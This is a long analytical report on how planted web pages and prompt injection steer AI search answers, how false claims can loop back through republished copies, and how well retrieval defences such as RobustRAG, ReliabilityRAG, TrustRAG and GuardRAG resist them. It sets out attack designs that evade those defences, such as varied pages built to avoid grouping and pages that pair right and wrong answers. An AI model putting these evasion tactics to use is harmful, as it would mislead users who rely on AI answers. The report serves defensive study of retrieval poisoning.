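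The companies can have reason to refrain from attacking if they compete again every month. Suppose each will attack every month once the other has attacked. Compared with refraining, a company that attacks first gains $25,000 in the first month and loses $15,800 in every later month. Whether attacking is worthwhile depends on how much the company values future profits. If it values each month's profit at half as much as the previous month's, attacking is worth $109,200 in total and refraining $100,000. If it values each month's profit at 90% as much as the previous month's, attacking is worth $382,800 and refraining $500,000.

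Hu shows that both companies refrain if this percentage is at least

(*p* − 2*c*) / (*p* + (1 − *β*)*p*²)

where *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds, *c* is its cost as a share of the market, and *β* is the share of the market's value that remains when both attacks succeed. With the numbers above, the threshold is 61%. If an equally effective attack cost only $14, the price Liu and colleagues paid their vendor, the threshold would rise to 73%.

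An established company values next month's profit almost as much as this month's, so Hu's model predicts that it would refrain from attacking. But many companies buy and sell manipulation. The prediction probably fails partly because Hu assumes each company can see whether the other has attacked. He acknowledges that real companies see only the results, which makes restraint harder to maintain. A purifier maker that loses its place in AI answers can't easily tell whether a rival paid for fake reviews or got good reviews from real customers. A seller who plans to drop a brand after a few months also has little reason to protect the market.

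In the model, a defence that makes attacks less likely to succeed can give companies more reason to attack. Suppose both companies value next month's profit at 60% of this month's. If attacks always succeed, both refrain, because mutual attacks would ruin the market every month. If a defence cuts the success rate to 60%, both attack. If it cuts the rate to 30%, they refrain again. This effect depends on the threat of permanent retaliation, so it may not apply to a crowded market where nobody knows who is attacking. By contrast, raising the cost of an attack always makes restraint easier in the model.

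### What slows a loop down

We can also use the growth model to compare the forces that work against a planted claim. Suppose that out of every 100 new pages, manipulators publish 5, writers copy 40 from AI answers, and independent writers produce 55. With *k* at 1.36, the long-run manipulated share is 11%. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Long-run manipulated share |
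|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Half of the copying writers check and drop manipulated claims | 7% |
| Manipulated pages disappear twice as fast as others | 4% |
| Independent writers publish 100 more pages per round | 3% |

Independent reporting has a large effect because it reduces the shares of both planted and copied pages. But the reporting has to be independent. A journalist who asks an AI search service which purifier is quietest and writes up the answer adds to *q* instead.

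A minority of writers can stop runaway growth by checking claims before repeating them. In the runaway case from the first table, *qk* was 1.06. If a quarter of the writers who copy the claim checked it and dropped it, *qk* would fall to 0.80 and the share would level off at about 25%. Ordinary users who check an answer protect themselves, but they affect the loop only if they would otherwise have repeated the claim online or if they report the error to someone who can fix it.

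A page correcting a false claim is more likely than general reporting to appear when someone asks about that claim. Fact-checks may have countered some of the Pravda network's stories this way. But a correction also repeats the claim, as the BBC did with Thomas Germain's hot-dog title. If the AI system copies the claim and leaves out the correction, the page has the same effect as another manipulated page.

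When old pages disappear, the manipulated share ends up lower only if manipulated pages disappear faster than others. If all pages disappear at the same rate, the share reaches the same level sooner. Paid articles could well disappear faster, because platforms delete spam and vendors stop paying for websites. Copies are likely to last longer, because they are on ordinary websites whose owners may not know anything is wrong.

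Most of these forces are weakest on subjects that few people write about. In the Halden example, the only four pages on the question are the planted review and three guides copied from AI answers, so the manipulated share is already 100%. But a single independent noise test would make up a fifth of the pages, while one more review of a famous phone would make almost no difference.

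## Has a complete loop been observed on the open web?

Nobody seems to have documented a deliberate manipulation passing through all four links of a loop on the open web. The closest case was an accident in 2024, when Google's AI Overviews recommended putting glue on pizza, then repeated the advice weeks later, citing news coverage of the first mistake. AI systems already cite many machine-written pages, which could feed such loops, but outsiders can't tell how many of those pages came from AI answers.

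The table compares five cases against the four links. "Observed" means someone saw the link directly, for example in an answer's citations. "Inferred" means the link is only a likely explanation.

| Case | Deliberate? | Entry | Repetition | Republication | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glue on pizza, 2024 | No | Inferred | Observed | Observed | Observed |
| False news of a Google update, 2025 | Unknown | Observed | Observed | Inferred | Inferred |
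| An invented Google update, 2026 | Yes, as a test | Observed | Observed | Only of the original article | Not tested |
| Germain's hot-dog ranking, 2026 | Yes, as a test | Observed | Observed | Observed | Inferred |
| Grokipedia, 2025–26 | No sign of it | Not shown | Not shown | Observed | Observed, as citations |

### Glue on pizza

The first answer suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of glue into the sauce. The advice apparently came from a joke posted on Reddit a decade earlier, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI Overview tells you to eat glue. (Don’t.)*. Many news outlets then covered the mistake.

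In June 2024 a developer, Colin McMillen, found that when he asked Google how much glue to add to pizza, the AI Overview answered using news articles about the original error. 9to5Google and Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024) both reported this, and The Verge got the same result. *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) identifies the cited source as a Business Insider article about the error. That article would not have existed without the first answer, so this is good evidence that the claim returned to the AI Overview through a new page.

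The case is weaker evidence of amplification. McMillen's question already assumed that glue belongs on pizza, and nobody showed the advice spreading to other questions. Reporters at Fortune and 9to5Google could also no longer get an AI Overview for similar searches, probably because Google had turned it off for them. Roytburg suggests that the system will repeat such mistakes more often as journalists write more about them, but two bad answers to one question aren't enough to establish that.

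She also compares the case to "Google bombing", a prank from the 2000s in which people linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography until it became the top result for that phrase. The pranksters wanted to change the results, whereas the journalists who wrote about glue wanted to warn people. A manipulator could still exploit the same weakness by making a claim absurd enough to attract coverage, as Germain suspects happened with his hot-dog ranking.

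### False news about Google updates

*The AI Slop Loop*, a post by the SEO consultant Lily Ray (2026), gives the most detailed account of a suspected loop. "Slop" is a common name for low-quality machine-written content. The post describes an example Ray came across and an experiment she ran, which support different conclusions.

In September 2025 Ray asked Perplexity for the latest SEO news. It described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update", supposedly a major change to Google's rankings. Ray knew that Google had stopped naming such updates years ago, and none of her colleagues had contacted her about one. Perplexity cited two posts on SEO agencies' blogs, and she judged both to be machine-written. The false claim also appeared on other websites, and months later ChatGPT and Google's AI products still described the update as real.

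Ray's "working theory" is that one machine-written article invented the update, automated websites copied and reworded it, and AI systems then treated the number of sources as confirmation. Her post doesn't establish which site copied which, or that any of them took the claim from an AI answer. They may have copied the agency blogs directly, without using AI search. The later AI answers could also have arisen without a loop, because by her account the original posts were still online and AI systems still cited them. Some of the sites may have made up similar stories independently, since "Perspectives" was already the name of a Google search feature.

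She also says that the false posts are now part of the models' training data, but she reports no test with search turned off. When she questioned a model further about the update, its answers seemed to indicate that no such update had happened, which suggests that the model hadn't firmly learned the claim. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source* argues that cases like this one happen entirely through retrieval, because the false claims reached users much faster than any company could have retrained a model.

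Ray had much more control over her experiment in January 2026. She published a machine-written article on her own blog about another Google update that never happened, which the article said Google had approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, AI Overviews repeated the false claim, including the pizza detail. ChatGPT repeated the story too, but pointed out that it didn't match Google's official announcements. Ray's site was the only source, so the experiment clearly demonstrates entry and repetition.

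It doesn't demonstrate the other two links. Ray deleted the article after people told her they had seen the story through news feeds and scrapers (programs that copy web pages automatically). Those scrapers had copied her article, not the AI answers. She doesn't report asking the AI systems again after the deletion, which could have shown whether they would go on repeating the claim from the copies. PPC Land's coverage of her post says that the false information had by then been "re-cited across other surfaces", which is more than Ray claims.

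### An encyclopedia written by a chatbot

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's xAI, whose chatbot Grok generates or rewrites the articles. It launched in October 2025 with 885,279 articles, according to Search Engine Journal. Musk said the aim was to research whatever is publicly available on the internet and use it to correct Wikipedia's articles. Since the internet now includes a lot of machine-written text, Grokipedia's articles could repeat other models' errors.

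The Free Press Journal's *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* reports that ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, cited Grokipedia in several tests, but not for well-known controversies such as the January 6 insurrection. ChatGPT may therefore use Grokipedia mainly for obscure subjects with few other sources. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT's search draws on a broad range of public sources and viewpoints. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that Gemini has also cited Grokipedia and that the citations spread misinformation. But the entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence.

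These citations show that text written by one company's model reaches users of another's, but they don't show a manipulated page at the start. One error that Search Engine Journal describes doesn't seem to have come from a web page at all. Grokipedia said that the singer Feist's father had died in 2021 and cited a 2017 article, which couldn't have reported his death. Grok probably made it up. Grokipedia's reach may also have shrunk, because it had lost most of its visibility in Google by mid-February 2026.

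### How much raw material is there?

A loop needs pages whose claims come from AI answers. Nobody has counted those, but several teams have counted machine-written pages.

Druck and Smith found that 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their simulation's questions in January 2026 were machine-written, and 42.7% in June. They counted a page as machine-written if the detector GPTZero labelled it "AI" or "Mixed". Their company tested the detector for Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. GPTZero wrongly flagged 1.4% of 15,700 articles published before ChatGPT's release, and missed 0.07% of 6,000 articles generated by three recent models. Correcting for those errors would lower the January figure by less than one percentage point.

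However, Graphite didn't test articles that a model drafts and a person then edits. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran GPTZero on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists and experts had identified as publishers of AI slop, and it missed about 30% of them. People may have written some of those articles, so the true miss rate could be lower. If GPTZero did miss 30% of machine-written pages, the January figure would rise to about 55%.

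The choice of questions also has a large effect on the machine-written share. Of the 1,002 ChatGPT questions in the dataset, 843 were comparison questions, the kind that marketers most want to influence. In January, the share was 41.1% for comparison questions and 20.6% for open-ended ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall share would have been about 31%.

Graphite's commercial interest is a reason to look for independent figures, although its results haven't always made machine-written content look influential. Its *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* concluded in 2025 that such content did badly, making up 14% of the articles in Google's results and only 7% of those in first place. The table compares these figures with others, including *DeGenTWeb*'s count of websites and the estimate for the whole web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*.

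| Source | What it counted | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Druck and Smith | Pages cited by ChatGPT, mostly for comparisons, June 2026 | 42.7% |
| Druck and Smith | The same questions, January 2026 | 38.9% |
| Graphite | Articles cited by ChatGPT, 2025 | 18% |
| Graphite | Articles in Google's results, June 2025 | 14% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Pages cited by Copilot on politics, health and the environment | 27.8% |
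| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Pages cited by ChatGPT on the same questions | 7.3% |
| *DeGenTWeb* | Websites in Bing's results for how-to searches, 2025 | 13.6% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pages in Common Crawl, August 2026 | 24% |

The two Graphite figures for ChatGPT don't show that the share doubled between 2025 and January 2026, because the detector, the questions and the kinds of page all changed. The rise from January to June is better evidence of growth, since the questions stayed the same, although ChatGPT itself may have changed.

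The gap between 7.3% and 38.9% for ChatGPT probably comes mostly from differences in the questions. On public issues, AI systems can cite official sources, and government websites received a third of the citations to the 25 most-cited domains in Allaham and Diakopoulos' audit. The 7.3% is also a little low because it counts pages the researchers couldn't read as if they were human-written. If ChatGPT's pages were as readable as the rest, the figure would be about 10%. The choice of AI system also matters, since Copilot's share was almost four times ChatGPT's on the same questions.

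The figure for Bing counts websites that are mostly machine-written, and it is a lower bound because the free detector used to identify them misses text from the newest models. At least one mostly machine-written site appeared in the top 20 results for about two-thirds of the searches. If these sites were spread evenly across searches, they would need to make up only about 5% of the results to appear that often.

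The 24% estimate for the whole web includes pages that a person wrote and a model edited, and it corrects for detector errors. It is far below the forecast, repeated by PPC Land, that up to 90% of web content could be AI-generated by 2026. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected domains and 27.5% on the least connected. A search engine that favours well-connected sites will therefore tend to show a smaller share of machine-written pages than the web contains, except on subjects that those sites don't cover.

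None of these figures measures how many pages derive from AI answers. However, in a survey by the marketing agency NP Digital, reported by PPC Land, 36.5% of marketers said that incorrect AI-generated content had already been published. The survey doesn't show how many of those errors began with a manipulated search result.

### Why a loop is hard to prove

AI companies can see which pages their systems fetched for an answer, but outsiders usually see only the citations, which don't reliably show where a claim came from. Xu and colleagues split AI Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages didn't support 11.0% of them. In a test for the New York Times, described by Ray, the sources didn't fully support 56% of the *correct* answers that AI Overviews gave with Gemini 3. The two results are more compatible than they look, because if each claim has an 11% chance of being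 unsupported, an answer with seven independent claims has a 56% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

Running the same search on Google doesn't solve this problem, because AI Overviews often cite sites that aren't on the first page of results.

Web pages also copy each other without attribution and change the story in the process. Ray found the false September 2025 update and invented one of her own four months later. Something Inc., which retold her account on its website, says that she invented the September update herself and planted it in a handful of machine-written posts. Anyone who tried to trace that update through the company's page would wrongly conclude that it began as a deliberate experiment.

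Evidence also disappears. Google turned off the glue answer, and Ray deleted her article. Allaham and Diakopoulos couldn't extract text from 27% of the pages AI systems cited, partly because some were PDFs or images and others were inaccessible or gone. Researchers who want to trace a claim need to save the answer, its citations and the cited pages on the day they ask the question.

### A study that could settle the question

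A convincing study would put a different invented detail in each generation of pages. Suppose researchers invent a village lantern festival and publish a page saying it began with 37 lanterns. They ask several AI systems about the festival and write new articles from the answers, adding that the villagers keep the lanterns in a blue barn. They delete the first page. If a later answer mentions the barn, that detail must have come from the second generation of articles or from copies of them. The researchers write a third generation from that answer, add another detail, delete the second generation and ask again.

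They would need comparison groups to interpret the results. With 60 invented subjects, they could divide them at random into three groups of 20:

- For the first group, they write the new articles from AI answers, as described above.
- For the second, they write the new articles directly from the original page. Comparing the two groups would show whether text from an AI answer has an advantage.
- For the third, they delete the original page and publish nothing else. This shows how long AI systems continue to repeat a claim from stored copies.

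To measure amplification, the researchers would ask the same questions in every round and count how many answers repeat the original claim and how many sources those answers cite for it.

This would prove that a loop can close when researchers publish the new articles themselves. To find out whether it closes without their help, they would have to leave some of the original pages online and wait for strangers to repeat the claims. They could then distinguish copies of the page from copies of an AI answer by looking for details that only the answer contained. Ray's experiment happened to produce such a detail when the AI Overview connected her leftover pizza to Google's real problems with pizza questions in 2024. If a stranger's article about her fake update made the same connection, it would probably have come from the AI answer. The researchers would also have to check how often an AI system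 makes that connection when asked afresh, since the stranger's own chatbot could have added it independently.

Even if none of 60 planted claims came back without help, the true rate could be as high as 5%.

An AI company could study real subjects without planting anything, because it has records of both its past answers and the pages its system retrieves. It could look for new pages that closely match an earlier answer, then check whether the system used them later. Druck and Smith expect this matching to be harder than ordinary AI detection, and it would miss pages based on a competitor's answers. But it would also catch articles that people wrote from an AI answer, if they kept enough of its content. It would give the first real estimate of how many new pages take their claims from AI.

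## Which technical defences have been tested in retrieval, and how well do they work?

The best-tested defences work on the pages an AI system has already retrieved. On standard benchmarks, the strongest ones cut the success rate of planted pages from well over half to below 20%, as long as genuine pages outnumber the planted ones or the planted ones closely resemble each other. They offer much less protection for a subject like the Halden 3, where a few pages may all come from one source. Researchers have tested these defences almost entirely on single answers, not on repeated rounds of answering and republication.

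### Before a page enters the index

A search engine that rejects a bad page before indexing it protects every later answer from that page. Conventional spam classifiers look for technical signs of manipulation, such as cloaking, which a detector can find by requesting a page once as a crawler and once as a visitor and comparing the two versions. The detectors that Chen and colleagues at Fudan used to build SEO-Bench flagged only about 0.3% of the Google results they checked, assuming 50 results per search. Google's own filters had evidently left little for such detectors to find, so adding another classifier of the same kind would probably remove few pages. The Halden review uses neither cloaking nor a link farm, so detectors for those techniques would not catch it.

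A more ambitious approach is to detect machine-written text. Yu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, "perplexity filters" that would flag fluent pages with few attributed sources before they enter the index. Later results on a related use of perplexity, separating planted documents from clean ones, are discouraging. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the perplexity ranges of the two groups overlapped considerably, so a filter strict enough to catch most of the planted documents would also remove many clean ones.

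Commercial detectors such as GPTZero do better, but they also flag some human writing and miss some machine writing. The larger problem is that machine-written pages can be accurate. In the NAVER simulation, a perfect detector would have removed the search-optimised pages, which were more accurate than the originals. It would also have accepted a false review that a manufacturer paid a person to write.

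A provenance record lists who made a page and what they based it on. Yu and colleagues propose linking these records into a graph, which could show that three shopping guides all took their claims from one AI answer, something no text detector can establish. But the graph depends on publishers keeping honest records, and a writer who retypes claims from an AI answer leaves no trace. The researchers report no experiments on the graph or on their idea of tracking AI agents that publish on their own and isolating those that repeatedly produce false material.

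### Changing the ranking

Xion and Nejdl's experiments suggest that a developer could stop a ranker from favouring machine-written text by choosing what text to retrain it on. But Xion and Nejdl weren't testing a defence, and some of their retrained models became much worse at search. The benefit would also be small, because in the growth model, removing an average source bias would lower the long-run manipulated share by only 0.6 percentage points.

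Language-model rankers did well against deliberately false pages in the NAVER simulation, but Yu and colleagues consider them too expensive for many large systems.

Credibility weighting gives trusted pages more influence over the answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that uses search rank as a measure of credibility, because first place is harder for a manipulator to reach than fiftieth. The system retrieves 50 pages and gives each one 90% of the weight of the page above it. It then draws 20 random pairs of pages according to these weights, writes an answer from each pair, and checks whether the answers contradict each other.

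With these weights, the top page has about a 99% chance of appearing in at least one pair, and the bottom page about 2%, though the exact chances change when the system drops irrelevant pages. The researchers attacked this system with prompt injection, which is text that instructs the model to give a particular answer. With the small model Mistral-7B and questions about recent news, the attack succeeded about 22% of the time when the planted page ranked first and 1% when it ranked last. Two competing defences did better when the planted page ranked first, because rank-based weighting gives that page the most influence.

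The same weights put new sources at a disadvantage. If an independent laboratory has just published a noise test of nursery purifiers and its page ranks fortieth, the system has only about a 6% chance of reading it. Shen and colleagues note that developers could use PageRank or another reliability score instead of rank, but a new laboratory would probably score badly on those too.

Attackers can also exploit defences that trust whole domains, because many trusted domains publish posts from anyone. A domain-based score would have given the $14 vendor's posts on Sohu the same credibility as the portal itself. Shen and colleagues also cite CrAM, a method that adjusts a model's attention to each document according to the document's credibility, but it still requires a reliable credibility score.

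Diversity rules limit how many similar pages, or pages from one site, the system reads. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple rule that compares the embeddings of the retrieved pages and, when two have a similarity of at least 0.98 (the maximum is 1), keeps only the higher-ranked page. When the researchers added near-identical copies of correct passages, the rule removed an average of 2.2 pages per question and accuracy stayed at 90%. When they added reworded copies instead, it removed none. Someone who owns several sites could just as easily avoid a limit of one page per site.

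### A vote over ten pages

Suppose a search for the quietest nursery purifier retrieves ten pages, and the AI system answers the question separately from each one, then recommends the purifier named most often. If the Halden's maker has planted two of the pages and the other eight name a rival, the Merrow, the system recommends the Merrow. But if the maker has eight pages in the results, the Halden wins by eight to two, and the false answer appears to have strong support.

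In practice, many pages don't answer the question, so there are fewer votes to count. Shen and colleagues found that only 26% of the pages Google returned for their news questions contained the correct answer word for word. Suppose three of the ten pages name the Merrow, two name the Halden and five don't mention noise. The Halden still loses, but one more planted page would produce a tie.

Voting is also less reliable when the pages aren't independent. Suppose each page has a 20% chance of being wrong, and all the wrong pages name the Halden. If the ten pages are independent, six or more will be wrong only about 0.6% of the time. Now suppose one author runs eight of the ten sites under different names and designs. The system still counts eight votes, but those pages are right or wrong together, so the vote fails 20% of the time, as often as a single page would.

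The same thing can happen without a dishonest author. Different people wrote the three shopping guides in the Halden example, but they all got the laboratory claim from the same AI search service.

Refusing to answer when the vote is close would help with a tie, but not with the eight planted pages, which win the vote easily.

### RobustRAG and its guarantee

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) develops this kind of voting into a defence called RobustRAG. The model answers the question from each page separately, so a planted page can't affect how it reads the others. In the keyword version, the software extracts keywords from these answers and counts how many answers contain each one. It discards the rare keywords and gives the rest to the model, which writes the final answer without seeing the pages again.

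For some questions, the researchers could prove that RobustRAG would answer correctly whatever an attacker wrote on one of the ten pages, even if the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked. With Mistral-7B, they could prove this for 38 of 100 news questions. Without an attack, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. When the researchers planted a false passage, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against ordinary RAG and 15% of the time against RobustRAG. Accuracy under attack was 16% with ordinary RAG and 72% with RobustRAG.

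The guarantee covers fewer questions as the number of corrupted pages grows, and none when five of the ten are corrupted. At the default settings for short answers, a keyword needs only two votes out of ten, so two Halden pages would be enough to pass the name to the final model, which would have to choose between the Halden and the Merrow.

Isolation can reduce accuracy when a question requires facts from several pages. Zhou and colleagues found that RobustRAG reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 82% to 54% on HotpotQA, a benchmark of such questions, when there was no attack. Isolation also slows responses, but measurements of the delay differ. Xiang and colleagues found that responses took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as with ordinary RAG, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that they took 11 to 12 times as long, with 11 model calls per question. Zhou's team may have run those calls one after another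 instead of in parallel.

Another version of RobustRAG combines the predictions from all the pages one token at a time. If the two leading candidates are too close, it ignores the pages and uses the token the model would have chosen without them. For short biographies, requiring a larger gap raised the guaranteed quality score from about 46 to 51 out of 100, but lowered the score without an attack from 71 to 63. The system doesn't tell the reader that the sources disagreed. Shen and colleagues suggest that a system could present each well-supported view or ask the user a question, but leave this for future work.

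### Removing contradictions

The basic version of ReliabilityRAG also starts by answering the question separately from each of the ten pages it retrieves. It drops pages that don't contain an answer. A smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked pages. In the seven-to-three vote, it would keep the seven Merrow pages.

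The final model reads the complete pages in this group, so it loses less information than RobustRAG's keyword version. With GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG's biographies scored 80 out of 100, compared with 81 for ordinary RAG and 61 for RobustRAG. When Shen and colleagues put a false page in first place, ReliabilityRAG answered 70% of the news questions correctly and ordinary RAG 45%. Without an attack, they answered 76% and 77% correctly, respectively. With Mistral-7B, the defence increased the typical response time from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

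ReliabilityRAG's mathematical guarantee assumes that at most a fifth of the pages are corrupted, but the defence still helped beyond that point. When the four lowest-ranked of ten pages contained prompt injections, Mistral-7B answered 52% of the news questions correctly with ReliabilityRAG and 26% with RobustRAG. For this test, the researchers had replaced irrelevant pages with reworded relevant ones, so there were more relevant, uncorrupted pages than a real search would usually return.

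One of their checks casts some doubt on how much the contradictions matter. They reversed each contradiction result with a probability of 50%, which made the results no better than chance. With the planted page in last place, accuracy under prompt injection fell from 60% to 51%, still well above the 12% for ordinary RAG. Much of the protection in that case must therefore come from other parts of the system, such as dropping irrelevant pages or leaving out some pages at random.

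Shen and colleagues also designed an attack on the contradiction check, using a planted page that presented the right and wrong answers as alternatives. In the 50-page version of the system, this page survived the filter for 72% of questions when it was ranked first, compared with 61% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, because the final model often chose the right answer from the pair.

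Shopping questions are harder to protect this way. A page that adds the Halden to a list of quiet purifiers doesn't contradict a page that recommends the Merrow, so both can end up in the same group. The researchers acknowledge that their method relies on a consistent majority, which may not exist when a question has several valid answers.

### Checking pages against the model's own knowledge

TrustRAG combines two defences. The first divides the retrieved pages into two groups by their embeddings and removes a group if its pages are suspiciously similar. In the second, the model writes down what it learned about the question in training, compares this with the remaining pages, discards conflicting or irrelevant material, and selects either its training or the pages as the basis for its answer.

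Zhou and colleagues assumed an attacker who could add documents to the collection and knew how the retrieval worked. They tested the TrustRAG defence with Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. With one planted page among five, TrustRAG reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 9% and raised accuracy from 26% to 82%. With a poisoning rate of 100%, it reduced the success rate from 98% to 2% and still answered 83% of the questions correctly. It took about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

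Most of the 83% of answers that were correct probably came from the model's training, since false pages alone couldn't have supplied them and the same model answered 70% of the questions correctly without retrieval. Training doesn't explain the whole result, because TrustRAG got 67% right on HotpotQA under the same attack, while the model alone got 38%. But the result may not apply to the Halden, because a model trained before the purifier was released has no information about it to check the review against.

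Relying on the model's memory can also preserve old errors. A defence that gave GPT-4o's memory priority over current news pages could repeat the model's mistake about Ricky Hatton's death. If a planted claim had already reached the training data, the model's memory would match the planted pages.

### When agreement looks suspicious

TrustRAG's first stage gives little protection against a single planted page, because one page can't form a group. When this stage was used alone on Natural Questions, 50% of single-page attacks still succeeded, compared with 2% of attacks using two planted pages. Copying a page helps a manipulator win a vote, but the similarity between copies makes them easier to find.

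Jiao and colleagues built GuardRAG around this weakness. It retrieves ten pages instead of the usual five, removes near-identical copies and groups the rest by similarity. It then gives each group of three or more pages a suspicion score:

relevance × log(number of pages + 1) × compactness

Relevance is how similar the group is to the question, and compactness is how close its pages are to each other. GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score before the model writes its answer. This works if the planted pages are in the same group, which they were in 862 of 900 test cases.

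The table shows how often attacks on HotpotQA questions succeeded when three or five of the ten pages were planted. With InstructRAG, the model first explains which retrieved material is useful and then answers.

| Defence | GPT-4o, 3 planted | GPT-4o, 5 planted | Llama 2 13B, 3 planted | Llama 2 13B, 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 30% | 74% | 77% |
| RobustRAG | 30% | 33% | 33% | 62% |
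| InstructRAG | 27% | 87% | 44% | 80% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 16% | 46% | 18% | 48% |
| GuardRAG | 6% | 8% | 3% | 6% |

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG depend on honest pages outnumbering planted ones, so their poor results against five planted pages aren't surprising. With GPT-4o, ReliabilityRAG did worse than no defence. InstructRAG's figure of 87% is partly due to Jiao and colleagues counting an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response. A model that explains its sources might mention a false answer in order to reject it. But only 14% of InstructRAG's responses contained the correct answer, so the model was clearly misled in most cases.

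These results come from the team that designed GuardRAG. The test suits its method because the planted pages came from published attacks that generate several documents to support one false answer. Jiao and colleagues also tried an attacker who wrote 15 candidate pages and used feedback from the defence to pick five that were harder to group. With Llama 2 13B, that attack succeeded 23% of the time, and accuracy was 64%. An outsider attacking a commercial product wouldn't get such direct feedback, but could still publish varied pages and watch which ones affected the answers.

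In a milder attack, the researchers split five planted pages into a set of three and a set of two with different content. GuardRAG still removed 99% of them. Since it removes only one group, nearly all the planted pages must have ended up in the same group, so this was not a difficult test.

Honest pages can resemble each other too. When the researchers added reworded versions of correct passages, without any attack, GuardRAG removed 36% of the honest pages and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. If several reporters accurately describe the same noise test, GuardRAG may treat their articles as a coordinated attack. It also leaves groups of one or two pages alone, so it wouldn't remove the original Halden review.

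Voting treats agreement as evidence that a claim is true, while GuardRAG treats it as evidence of an attack. A system could avoid both extremes by keeping one page from each group of similar pages before voting. The eight Halden pages would then count once, and two noise tests by different laboratories could outvote them. Accurate articles about one noise test would also count once, which is reasonable because they depend on the same measurement. The rule would fail if whoever wrote the Halden pages made them different enough to be grouped separately. GuardRAG's experiments don't test this rule.

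### Defences over several rounds

Removing a page from the index affects all later answers from that search engine. Voting, contradiction checks and grouping by similarity protect one answer at a time and leave the planted page online. They can still slow the feedback loop, because a writer can't copy a false claim from an answer that leaves it out. In the growth model's example of optimised pages under BM25, a defence that always blocked 80% of manipulated claims would lower their long-run share from 11% to less than 6%.

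How well voting works depends on how common the false claim is, though. Suppose an AI system reads ten pages at random and repeats a claim only if at least six contain it. A claim on 30% of the available pages would appear in about 5% of answers, but a claim on 70% of the pages would appear in about 85%. Voting therefore suppresses a false claim while it is rare and amplifies it once it is common. On a subject with only four or five pages, a few copied articles are enough to make a false claim common.

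Grouping by similarity, by contrast, misses a lone planted page but works better once many copies exist, at least if the copies remain alike. The self-written articles in Druck and Smith's simulation might be easy to group because their content quickly became uniform. Articles that different people write from the same AI answer would probably be harder to group.

The experiments with RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG, TrustRAG and GuardRAG all measured single answers and did not turn those answers into new pages. The NAVER simulation ran in rounds, but its answers did not influence later pages.

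*Spiral of Silence* tested a detector for machine-written text as a defence in a simulation where the answers became new documents. The detector kept more human-written pages in the results but made the answers less accurate. The experiment used ordinary questions without planted answers, so it doesn't show whether the detector would have stopped a manipulation.

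## What can search companies, publishing platforms and regulators change?

Google says its spam rules cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine, and it released four spam updates in 2026. The known cases mostly involve sites that mass-produced low-value pages. A single false review on a respectable site is harder to catch. Consumer law covers undisclosed paid reviews, but a regulator has to prove someone paid.

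### What Google's policy says

Google used to define spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating its systems "into ranking content highly", according to a comparison by Search Engine Land. The definition now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google's *Latest documentation updates* dates this change to May 15, 2026, and calls it a clarification. *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* (Ticong, 2026) links the change to the BBC's experiment and reports that Google says it already enforced these rules.

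Most of the specific bans are older than AI search. They cover cloaking, hidden text, keyword stuffing, bought links and "scaled content abuse" (producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings). Google also tries to keep out pages that intentionally display false information about a business or service. This rule could cover the false review of the Halden 3, but Google uses automated systems to find such pages, and software can't determine from a review whether a laboratory tested the purifier.

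Google can lower the ranking of pages that break its rules or remove them from its results. Software imposes most of these penalties, but a human reviewer can also impose one, which Google calls a manual action. The site's owner can then ask Google to reconsider. Sites that keep evading the rules can also lose access to features such as Top Stories. Since April 2026, Google may use spam reports from the public as grounds for a manual action, so a rival purifier maker could prompt one by reporting the Halden review.

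The rules on paid links are poorly suited to AI answers. Google allows a company to pay for a link if the page's code marks it as sponsored or as a link that search engines should not count. The Halden's maker could comply by marking its link this way or by omitting the link, and an AI system could still read the review and repeat the laboratory claim.

### Where optimisation becomes manipulation

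Suppose the maker of the rival Merrow purifier measures its noise, explains the method and publishes the results under clear headings. This is ordinary GEO, and Google recommends original, well-organised content like this. If the Halden's maker generates 400 near-identical pages, one for each way a parent might ask about quiet purifiers, it breaks the rule on scaled content. Hiding instructions to an AI system in white text on a white background is also clearly banned. Microsoft's guidelines for Bing prohibit text meant to instruct Bing's language models, and list removal from the results as a possible penalty.

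Google's rules are less clear about paid praise on other websites. Its guide says that seeking "inauthentic mentions" isn't as helpful as it might seem, which is advice and not a ban. But buying such mentions to change AI answers seems to fit the new definition of spam.

Lily Ray calls it a grey area when companies rank themselves first in their own "best of" lists, because such lists imply an independent evaluation but rarely contain evidence of one. In *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?*, she examined software companies that lost visibility in Google's results in January 2026. The table shows the six companies for which she gives the size of the fall. The last column is calculated from her counts.

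| Fall in visibility | Lists ranking the company first | Indexed pages in that section of the site | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|
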